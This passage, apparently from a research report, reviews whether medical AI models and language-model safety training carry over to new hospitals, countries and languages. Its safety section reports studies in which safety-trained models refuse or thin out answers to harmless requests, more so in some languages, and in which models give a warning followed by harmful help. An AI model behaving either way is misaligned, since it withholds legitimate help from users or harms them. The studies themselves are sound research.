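Later studies have tested models on images from other machines. *MamaDino* (Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug, 2026) compared British women who developed cancer within about three years of a mammogram with women who didn't, matched by age and make of machine. Mirai's AUROC was 0.713 at four screening services and 0.676 at a fifth, in Oxford. About a third of the Oxford exams used GE machines. Mirai scored 0.705 on Oxford's Hologic images and 0.622 on its GE images, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

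These scores are lower than those in the seven-hospital study, but the task was harder because matching by age prevents a model from using age to predict cancer. Santeramo and colleagues' own model, trained on data from 53,883 women at the four services, did only slightly better than Mirai at those services (0.736) and no better in Oxford (0.677). By Rockenschaub and colleagues' check, Mirai lost little accuracy from being trained in Boston. But the British model used images with about a thirteenth as many pixels as Mirai's, so a stronger local model might have shown a larger gap.

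In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared Mirai with three other risk models on 112,621 mammograms from two British sites, one using Philips machines and the other GE. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. Under an agreement with the companies involved, the researchers didn't disclose which results belonged to which model.

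Mirai is probably the model that scored 0.65. RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* (2025) describes an earlier study of Mirai alone, by much of the same team and also at two British centers with different machines. In that study, the 20 percent of women with the highest scores had 42.4 percent of the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. In the 2026 comparison, the figure was 41.9 percent for the weakest model and at least 47.7 percent for the others. The weakest model's figures for the top 1, 5 and 10 percent of scores also nearly match those from the earlier study.

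The weakest model was the only one whose AUROC differed significantly between machines, at 0.62 on Philips and 0.68 on GE. At least two of the other three were trained on images from several makes of machine. If the weakest model is Mirai, the difference seems to result from training on one manufacturer's images, though the models differ in many other ways. *Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction* (Allegretto, 2025) reports preliminary findings from the United States that Mirai's two-year AUROC differed significantly between types of machine.

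Unfamiliar machines can't explain Mirai's weak result in Mexico. Avendano and colleagues tested it on 3,110 women at a private breast center, 76 of whom developed cancer. The C-index was 0.63 both overall and on Hologic images alone. It was 0.55 on images from another manufacturer, IMS, but only 11 women in that group developed cancer. The timing of the cancers probably explains part of the low score. Only 4 of the 76 were diagnosed within a year, whereas about a quarter of those in the Boston test set were diagnosed within six months. The Mexican study also included women who had already had breast cancer, whom Yala and colleagues had excluded from the Boston test.

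Despite the poor ranking, Mirai's predicted risks in Mexico were right on average, with 0.99 cancers observed for each one predicted. A model can also rank women well but misjudge the risk for some of them. *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) tested Mirai on 12,308 women at the Mayo Clinic, where its C-index of 0.71 was at least as good as those of three clinical risk models. Its predictions were also close overall, with 0.96 cancers observed for each one predicted. But Mirai overestimated the risk for the half of women at lowest risk, who had only 0.68 invasive cancers for each one predicted.

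The additional error for invasive cancer comes entirely from using Mirai, which learned to predict breast cancer of any kind, to predict a narrower outcome. Of the 250 cancers at Mayo, 176 were invasive, and multiplying 0.96 by 176/250 gives the invasive cancer figure of 0.68. A hospital could correct this error on average without any new images.

Even so, hospitals that use Mirai may need local data to choose a threshold. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes Mirai's use in a safety-net setting, where the researchers ran the model on 114,229 local mammograms and then set the threshold to flag the top 10 percent of scores.

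### Google's retinopathy model in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Screening programs look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by ophthalmologists. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that the network had a sensitivity above 96 percent and a specificity above 93 percent on two independent sets of images.

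The training photographs came from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. These sources were much broader than Mirai's single hospital, but they did not include Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested a later version of the model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national program. The model caught 97 percent of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist, while the program's human graders caught 74 percent. Specificity was similar, at 96 percent for the model and 98 percent for the graders.

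The largest results from routine use come from India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom the system had screened. For severe or worse retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0 percent and its specificity 96.4 percent. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, so Brant and colleagues counted none of them as a clinically important miss.

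These results show that the model remained accurate in everyday use on a very large scale. The Thai test is better evidence of whether the model stays accurate in a new population, because Indian hospitals had supplied part of the original training data. One of those hospitals was Aravind Eye Hospital, where some of the study's researchers work.

### Why these models might have transferred

None of these studies trained Mirai or the retinopathy model on smaller or more varied datasets and then repeated the outside tests, so the explanations for why the models succeeded are mostly conjecture, with some indirect evidence.

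The disease may look much the same everywhere. A small hemorrhage in the retina presumably looks the same in Bangkok as in California. If so, the difference between countries is close to covariate shift, the most favorable case for narrow training data. There is some evidence that visible signs matter for Mirai's predictions. RSNA's *Evaluation of Mirai on ChiMEC high-risk cohort* describes a test on women in Chicago. In experiments with mirrored images, Mirai did worse when it was given only images of the breast that stayed healthy, which suggests that it relies on early changes in the breast where the cancer later appears. But this does not show that those changes look alike in different countries. Mirai's five-year AUROC in Chicago was also only 0.65, in a sample with many high-risk women.

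Standardized imaging probably helps too. Mammography uses the same four views almost everywhere, and Mirai's weaker results on GE and Philips machines suggest that its accuracy depends on using the kind of machine it was trained on. Oxford is the most useful comparison because the women screened on each make of machine attended the same screening service. But the researchers didn't assign women to machines at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

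The models may also have transferred because hospitals define the outcomes in the same way. A biopsy confirms breast cancer by much the same criteria in Stockholm and Taipei, and ophthalmologists share an international scale for grading retinopathy, whereas the sepsis studies used several definitions. The Mayo result shows that changing the outcome can worsen a model's calibration without affecting how well it ranks risk (the C-index was 0.71 for both invasive cancer and all cancers). No study has tested whether shared definitions are why the models transferred.

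Of the possible explanations, only the steps to keep the model from relying on shortcuts were studied in a deliberate experiment. Adversarial training hid which imaging machine had produced each image in the Boston data, but the experiment did not show that this improved predictions in Sweden or Taiwan.

Screening images may also give a model fewer shortcuts to learn than images from hospital care do. Women usually have a screening mammogram before anyone suspects cancer, so the image shouldn't show traces of treatment, like the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Mirai was also trained on data from only one hospital, so it couldn't use differences in cancer rates between hospitals to make its predictions. This would fit the chest X-ray results, where adding data from a second hospital sometimes made performance worse, but it too is untested.

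### Accurate grades in clinics that could not always use them

The 2019 Thai test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses at 11 Thai clinics used Google's system with their own patients. The system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21 percent, as too poor to grade.

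Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room, a patient's pupils stay small, less light reaches the camera, and the photograph comes out dim. The system's developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong grades. But patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a hospital, which could mean a day's travel and lost pay. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs in which they could see no sign of disease, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The system also needed an internet connection to upload each photograph. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

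A model's sensitivity on usable photographs can therefore be much higher than the share of cases a screening program finds. Suppose the system rejects the photographs of 21 percent of patients with retinopathy, and half of those patients never go to the hospital. With a sensitivity of 97 percent on the remaining photographs, the program would find only about 87 percent of cases, even if the hospital missed no cases.

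Other systems have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* reports that missing images prevented one retinopathy model from analyzing 5.7 percent of patients and another from analyzing 7.8 percent. The second model requires two images of each eye, so it can't process a patient who has only one eye.

More photographs from well-equipped clinics would not have solved the problem in Thailand. Training on dim photographs from clinics like these might have helped the system grade more of them safely, but taking the photographs in a darker room would also have helped. The loss of the internet connection was a separate problem that training data could not have fixed.

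## Health-record models pretrained on very large populations

Google's eye model was trained on about 128,000 photographs, while some health-record models have now been trained on the medical histories of more than 100 million patients. Even a collection that large may not include people like those at a new hospital, depending on how the developers gathered it. Researchers have also seldom tested these models on patients from a place that supplied no training data.

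### Predicting the next event

Developers turn each patient's history into a list of coded events, such as high blood pressure at 52, type 2 diabetes at 58 and a heart attack at 66. They then train the model to predict each event from the ones before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Doctors don't have to label the records, because the next event serves as the label.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, describe Delphi-2M, a model of this kind that covers 1,256 diagnoses and death. For each one it estimates a daily rate, λ, which gives the chance of the event within a year:

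probability within a year = 1 − e^(−365.25λ)

A rate of 0.00003 per day, for example, means a chance of about 1.1 percent over a year. Dividing one diagnosis's rate by the sum of all the rates gives the probability that this diagnosis comes next. The model can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years by repeatedly drawing the next event and its date from these rates.

### Delphi-2M in Denmark

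Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They then tested it unchanged on the national records of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. In both countries, the model used records up to a cutoff date to predict new diagnoses in a one-year period that began one year after that date. The gap keeps illnesses that doctors were already investigating at the cutoff from inflating the model's measured accuracy.

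Delphi-2M's average AUROC was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. That drop is smaller than the average drop of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found for intensive care models, though Delphi-2M started from a lower score. Shmatko and colleagues also report an average of 0.76 for British participants held out of training, but that average includes predictions made shortly before a diagnosis, so it isn't comparable with the Danish score.

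The change of country may account for even less than 0.02, because the two tests also differed in other ways. The Danish records had no information on smoking, alcohol or body weight, and they came from hospitals, while the British ones also included family doctors' records and participants' own reports. Most people in the British test had also supplied earlier records for training. But both tests seem to have compared people aged 50 to 80 without matching them by age. Most diseases become more common with age in any country, so even a model using only age and sex should transfer fairly well.

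Scores for many individual diseases changed by more than the small average drop. The Danish test covered 796 diagnoses, and the British and Danish AUROCs correlated at 0.76 across diagnoses. Each set had a standard deviation of 0.09, so the change between countries had a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, AUROC fell by more than 0.06 for about a quarter of the diagnoses and was higher in Denmark for over a third. Some of this variation is due to chance, because the test included diagnoses with as few as 25 cases.

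This is still the best evidence that a pretrained health-record model can work in a new population with no local data. But Denmark is a fairly easy test for a British model, since both countries are wealthy and have public health care.

### What the volunteers left out

UK Biobank recruited people aged about 40 to 70, so its data include no deaths before recruitment. Delphi-2M learned from these data and underestimates mortality at the ages when people joined. The gap also affects the data on cancers and other deadly diseases, because people who had already died of them could not volunteer.

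The volunteers also reported their smoking, alcohol use and weight when they joined, which was when deaths began to appear in the data. A model could therefore have learned to associate having these entries with a higher risk of death, whatever the entries said. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved them to random times, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, alcohol and weight in the model.

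Delphi-2M also learned to use the source of a person's records as a shortcut, much like the scanner type in chest X-rays. UK Biobank lacks hospital records for some participants and family doctors' records for others. For diseases found only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times as high for people who had other hospital records as for people who had none. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in the hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from the way UK Biobank assembled its data.

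UK Biobank's volunteers include nobody who died before joining, and recruiting ten times as many in the same way would not change that. National registers like Denmark's would help more because they cover everyone. UK Biobank's participants are also healthier and wealthier than average, so the model's predicted risks may be too low for the general population even when it ranks people's risks correctly.

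### The Cosmos models

Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, also runs Cosmos, a collection of records from more than 300 million patients. As of August 2025, the records came from 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, called Comet, trained on the records of 118 million adults in Cosmos. Epic later renamed the models Curiosity.

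A Cosmos model estimates a patient's risk of an event by simulating many possible futures and counting how often the event occurs. If heart failure appears in 6 of 60 simulations, the estimated risk is 10 percent. The largest model matched or beat single-task models on most of 78 tasks. For example, its AUROC for predicting 30-day readmission was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best single-task model.

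The researchers also worked out how to divide a given amount of computing power, C, between a larger model and longer training:

best number of parameters ∝ C^0.520

best amount of training data ∝ C^0.512

With ten times the computing power, the best model has about 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as much data. Larger models trained this way predicted patients' futures better on nearly every task.

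The largest model processed 1.7 trillion tokens (the codes that make up the histories), but the training set contained only about 136 billion, so the model went through the same records about 12 times. "Scale" here therefore doesn't mean more patients. Waxler and colleagues also didn't vary the number of health systems, so their results can't show whether the same number of patients from ten systems would have worked as well.

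The researchers also did not test the models at a health system absent from training. They randomly assigned 90 percent of patients to training and 10 percent to testing, so the same institutions supplied both groups. This internal validation may be the right test for the intended users, because Epic offers Cosmos tools only to health systems that contribute data. But an average over 310 systems could hide poor results at some of them, and the performance of Epic's old sepsis model varied widely even among nine hospitals.

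*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model trained on 172 million patients, again with a random split by patient. Its AUROC for readmission was 0.799, up from 0.772 for its predecessor, but its AUROC for new asthma in adults fell slightly. The researchers changed the records, the model's size and the training method together, so the extra patients may not explain the gains. They say hospitals still need to validate and calibrate the model locally.

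The new model also covers children, whom the first Cosmos models had excluded because their care differs so much from adults'. Epic added children's records and new codes for birth weight, weeks of pregnancy and narrower age groups, rather than relying on the records of 118 million adults. The model predicts asthma attacks about as well in children as in adults, but it is worse at predicting sickle cell crises in children, with AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.847 compared with 0.915 in adults.

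*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) suggests that larger models aren't always better. Its models, in five sizes, were trained on insurance claims from 2.3 million patients to fill in hidden codes instead of predicting the next event. The largest, with 101 million parameters, filled in codes best. But a model with 11 million parameters was best at predicting who would start a new medication, and took less than a quarter as long to train. Predictions of new diseases kept improving up to 32 or 101 million parameters.

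The Japanese claims came from 32 hospitals chosen at random from a database of 519. Aratake and colleagues also split the patients at random, and they list the lack of external validation as a limitation. External validation could use data from the other 487 hospitals.

### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) measured how much local data a hospital still needs when it starts from a pretrained model. Their model was pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford. They tested it at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC dataset. The eight test tasks included predicting death and severe anemia.

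Unlike Delphi-2M in Denmark, the Stanford model was always tested with some training on local data. It turned each patient's history into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier trained on local patients used those numbers to predict each outcome. In a second version, the researchers first continued the model's pretraining on the new hospital's unlabeled records. The table gives average AUROCs.

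| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model with a local classifier | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Same type of model pretrained only on local records | 0.899 | 0.848 |

The Stanford model's lead over the decision trees became statistically significant only after further pretraining on local records. This raised the AUROC by about 0.02 at each hospital, so the model could still learn things from local records that it had not learned from Stanford's. But the further pretraining needed far fewer local records than pretraining from scratch. With 10 percent of the Toronto records or 40 percent of the Boston ones, the adapted model did about as well as a model pretrained from scratch on all of that hospital's records.

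In the study's best-known result, the adapted model needed only 128 labeled local examples per task to match decision trees trained on all the local labels. The study used more local data than those 128 examples, however. According to the preprint, *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023), the full local pretraining sets had up to 1.6 million patients in Toronto and 290,000 in Boston. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on a separate, full-sized set of labeled local patients.

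Half of the 128 examples were meant to be patients who had the outcome, and such patients can be hard to find. Only 92 of 37,960 Toronto patients developed severely low sodium. At that rate, a hospital would have to review about 26,000 admissions to find 64 cases.

Guo and colleagues also tested the Toronto model in Boston and the Boston model in Toronto. The Toronto model was trained on more than five times as many patients, but it scored 0.066 below the local model in Boston, while the Boston model scored only 0.048 below the local model in Toronto. The number of patients evidently didn't determine how well the models transferred, although the Boston patients had more recorded events in total. The Stanford model transferred better than either one. Guo and colleagues credit its larger and more diverse population, which included both adults and children, but they can't separate the effect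 of size from that of diversity.

Some of the local data probably made up for codes the model didn't know. The Stanford model skipped any code outside its vocabulary, so it processed 51 percent fewer events in Toronto than the local model did, and 31 percent fewer in Boston. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (Nicora, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used the same model at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, where the problem was worse for some kinds of data. The researchers could translate 98 percent of the diagnosis codes but only 36 percent of the drug codes.

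In Pavia, regression models trained on local patients used the Stanford model's numbers to predict how long patients would stay. The best one explained 70.5 percent of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale). Much of that probably reflects differences between departments, since the median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation. Within rehabilitation it explained only 33 percent, while a model that counted each patient's codes explained 36 percent. Within oncology, the figures were 16 and 17 percent, respectively. Nicora and colleagues conclude that the Stanford model generalizes, but in these two departments it offered no advantage over counting codes.

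### When a hospital's own records are enough

If the benefit of pretraining comes from training on many patients' records, hospitals could gain by training a model together. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the updated parameters to a central server, so patients' records never leave the hospital. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back for another round.

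In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 122,251 intensive care stays at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital. Experts had already converted all three sets of records into a common format. The table gives average AUROCs across 12 outcomes for models that did not use federated training.

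| Model | Tested where it was trained | Tested at another health system | Trained on all three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Pretrained event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

At a new health system, the pretrained model lost about a third as much performance as the decision trees. However, the paper doesn't make clear where the researchers trained the final classifiers that turned the model's output into predictions. If they used labeled patient records from the new system, the pretrained model benefited from local data that the decision trees lacked.

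Models pretrained on more stays did not consistently transfer better to other hospitals. Northwestern had almost twice as many stays as the Boston hospital, but at the University of Chicago, Northwestern's model scored 0.776 and Boston's scored 0.784. At Northwestern, the model from the University of Chicago, which had the fewest stays, scored 0.796, compared with 0.784 for Boston's. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

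Models trained on all three sources pooled together averaged only 0.006 higher than models trained and tested at the same health system. Federated training performed nearly as well as pooled training, but no better than training on all of a system's own records. It helped most when a hospital had little data. Burkhart and colleagues found that local models generally caught up after about 3,000 local examples, similar to what Londschien and colleagues found for simpler intensive care models.

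Pretraining therefore seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the local data a hospital needs. A small hospital gains the most, since it might take years to collect data from 3,000 intensive care stays. Even if it uses a pretrained model unchanged, it still needs some labeled records from its own patients to check the predictions.

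## Safety training across languages and cultures

Language models learn from text in many languages, but their safety training often relies on examples that are mostly in English and reflect the judgments of a small group of people. This can cause two problems for users elsewhere. A model may fail to follow a rule in Korean that it learned in English, or it may follow the rule in a country where most people think a different answer is right, which is a form of concept shift. More English examples could help with the first problem if the model processes the two languages in similar ways, but developers can't learn from them what people in another country think.

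### How judgments become behavior

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, which a pretrained model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

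A common formula for turning rewards into preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, where r is an answer's reward:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 70 percent of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards is about 0.85, and training pushes the language model toward answers like A. The standard error of the 70 percent is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 annotators and about 0.5 with 10,000. But suppose only 40 percent of people in another country prefer A. The 70 percent estimate is 30 points too high for them, and the model learns to favor the answer that most of them like less. As in the hemoglobin example, adding more annotators from the same population doesn't correct this error.

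A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were at the start.

Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI (2022). This reduces the need for human judgments, but somebody still has to choose the principles, and how the model interprets them depends on its own training.

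### Who supplies the judgments

About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), and most of the prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

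Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers who had supplied no training data to rate InstructGPT, and these labelers preferred its answers about as often as those who had supplied it. This test is closer to internal than external validation, because people hired by the same company for the same work may well have similar tastes. Ouyang and colleagues say broader groups of users still need study.

Public preference datasets have since become more varied. The table compares three of them, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. HH is Anthropic's 2022 data on helpful and harmless answers, and PRISM is described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024).

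| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

HH has over six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but they come from a narrower group of annotators, who each supplied almost 1,500 on average.

It is hard to know whose judgments shape current models. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, point out that the safety training data of the four widely used models they tested is not public, though anyone can download the models. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between research on English and on other languages is growing, and that even widely used languages other than English received little attention.

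### English training that worked in 17 languages

The best evidence that English training can be enough comes from an experiment on toxic text, such as insults and threats. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. After training, they gave the models openings in 17 languages that were likely to produce toxic text, and generated 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged across the languages.

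| Model | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2 percent of those models' trainable parameters. The text also became somewhat less fluent.

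To find out why the training transferred, Li and colleagues studied neurons in mGPT, each of which responds to some pattern in the text so far and makes certain next words more likely. Using English data, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. These neurons promoted related words in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in the other languages activated them too. After the English training, the neurons became less active in every language.

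The researchers then turned down the same 36 neurons by hand, without any training. The average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, which is good evidence that these neurons help cause the toxic text.

Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li and colleagues measured how well mGPT's internal representations could match a sentence to its English translation. The better the match for a language, the more toxicity fell in that language (a correlation of 0.73). The English preference data was therefore enough only to the extent that pretraining had already given the model a shared representation of the languages. Similarly, pretraining on varied photographs may have made up for the polyp models' small set of medical images.

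The training would probably work less well across the world's languages as a whole than it did in the experiment. The software that scored toxicity supports only fairly widely used languages, so the test left out the languages where transfer would be hardest. Li and colleagues also didn't analyze how much the training reduced insults specific to one culture, which the English examples are unlikely to have included.

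### Weaker transfer for refusals

Training in English seems to transfer less well to other languages when the aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests. An early test, *All Languages Matter* (2023), found that English safety training carried over only partly. *MPO* (2025) found that three models favored safe answers over unsafe ones much less strongly in languages with less training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites similar findings and criticizes earlier reviews for treating African languages as part of one general "low-resource" group.

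The difference may arise because toxicity is often visible in the words themselves, whereas deciding whether to refuse requires working out what an answer could be used for. None of these studies tested that explanation.

Safety training can also make answers to harmless requests worse. Yoon and colleagues studied this with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. They translated 300 English prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and gave them to each model and to a counterpart without its safety behavior. Another model judged which answer was more helpful, and the "safety cost" in a language is how often it chose the counterpart's answer.

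Safety training made Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 less helpful on harmless requests, and the loss was larger in the other languages than in English. This is surprising because the developers of both models emphasize multilingual support, and safety training had reduced harmful answers by fairly similar amounts across languages. Apparently the rule against harmful answers carried over to the other languages better than the ability to recognize a harmless request and answer it fully. Outright refusals explained most of the loss only on the hardest set of prompts. On the other two sets, the models usually answered, but with less practical detail.

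Qwen3 showed the reverse pattern, with the highest safety cost in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety behavior often failing to activate in other languages, which also left speakers of those languages less protected from harmful answers. To test this, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one copy on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The table shows the safety cost in this experiment and for the larger Qwen3 model that the developer released.

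| Language | English-only safety data | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

The English safety examples evidently affected English answers most. The copy without safety data was also trained on more non-English text, but that is unlikely to explain the pattern. The extra text should have helped that copy win more often in the other languages, where it instead won less often.

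The Chinese row is the most informative. In the released model, the cost in Chinese was almost the same as in English, but in the model trained with English-only safety data, it was close to the cost in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues think the developer, a Chinese company, did much more safety training in Chinese. If so, data in a language changes behavior in that language in ways that English data doesn't. But this remains an inference, because the released model is also four times as large and its developer hasn't published the training data.

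The measurements depend on an automated judge. Yoon and colleagues compared its choices with those of three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they agreed 88 to 93 percent of the time. Nobody ran this check for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

### Tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises by these institutes. The second included a test of safeguards in ten languages, and the third, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covered agentic tasks.

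Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the language test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes gave two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same prompts in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Human raters found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in the other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points.

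Those averages include prompts designed to trick the models, so the results for plain requests are more relevant here. On privacy, English did worse than other languages. Its share of acceptable answers was about 8 percentage points below that of the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference, but the result still shows that a model isn't always safest in the language with the most training data.

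Each language had different raters, and some may have been stricter than others. Vij and colleagues found that over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. But most languages had few raters, and the reported results come from a single run. Some answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili were partly gibberish, which makes it hard to tell poor safety training from poor command of the language.

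An automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others, disagreeing with the human raters on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu, but on no more than 5 percent in English. Often the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human rater thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

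Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. In Britain, copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is still protected there. Refusing the request would therefore be right in Britain but unhelpful in Canada, even if the rule were translated better.

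### When people disagree about the right answer

Many questions people ask language models, unlike those about a country's copyright law, have no definite answer. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues deliberately collected opinions on such questions. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the British and American populations. Each participant talked with some of 21 models and rated their answers. The researchers encouraged conversations about personal values and controversial subjects. All participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

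Models ranked differently depending on who rated them. One version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while one version of Llama ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this is chance, because rankings varied a lot even between random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model might do badly in one region because people there asked harder questions. But people disagreed about answers even when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

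Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew a sample of people, found the model that the sample rated highest, and checked how much other people liked it. Larger samples from the whole population tended to choose better models than smaller ones, but the makeup of the sample also mattered. When only American men chose, the result was generally worse for the American sample as a whole than when a representative sample of the same size chose.

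Models can suit a population well on average and still serve some groups worse. The models chosen by a sample of 100 white Americans were at least as good for the whole American sample as those chosen by 100 representative people, but they were worse for people who weren't white. No amount of extra feedback would make a single model everyone's favorite. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared among up to four models.

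Zhang and colleagues ran a larger survey, of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used 60 everyday prompts and wrote answers that reflected different values. For someone grieving a loss, for instance, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. The survey focused on two of the main ways in which values differ around the world:

- traditional and religious values, or secular ones
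- an emphasis on economic and physical security, or on personal freedom and self-expression

In every country, people's average choices centered on the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned clearly toward each combination of values. A developer therefore can't learn what Indians or Americans want by asking a few similar people from each country.

The 21 models in this study were much more alike than the people were. Nearly all their English answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. Even that figure overstates the match, because it counts everyone who scored at or above the lowest model score on both measures. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and security-minded answers.

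The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because people chose from prepared answers while the models wrote their own with no information about the user. A model that tends to give secular answers by default might still give a religious one to someone who asks for it.

### Answers too similar to learn from

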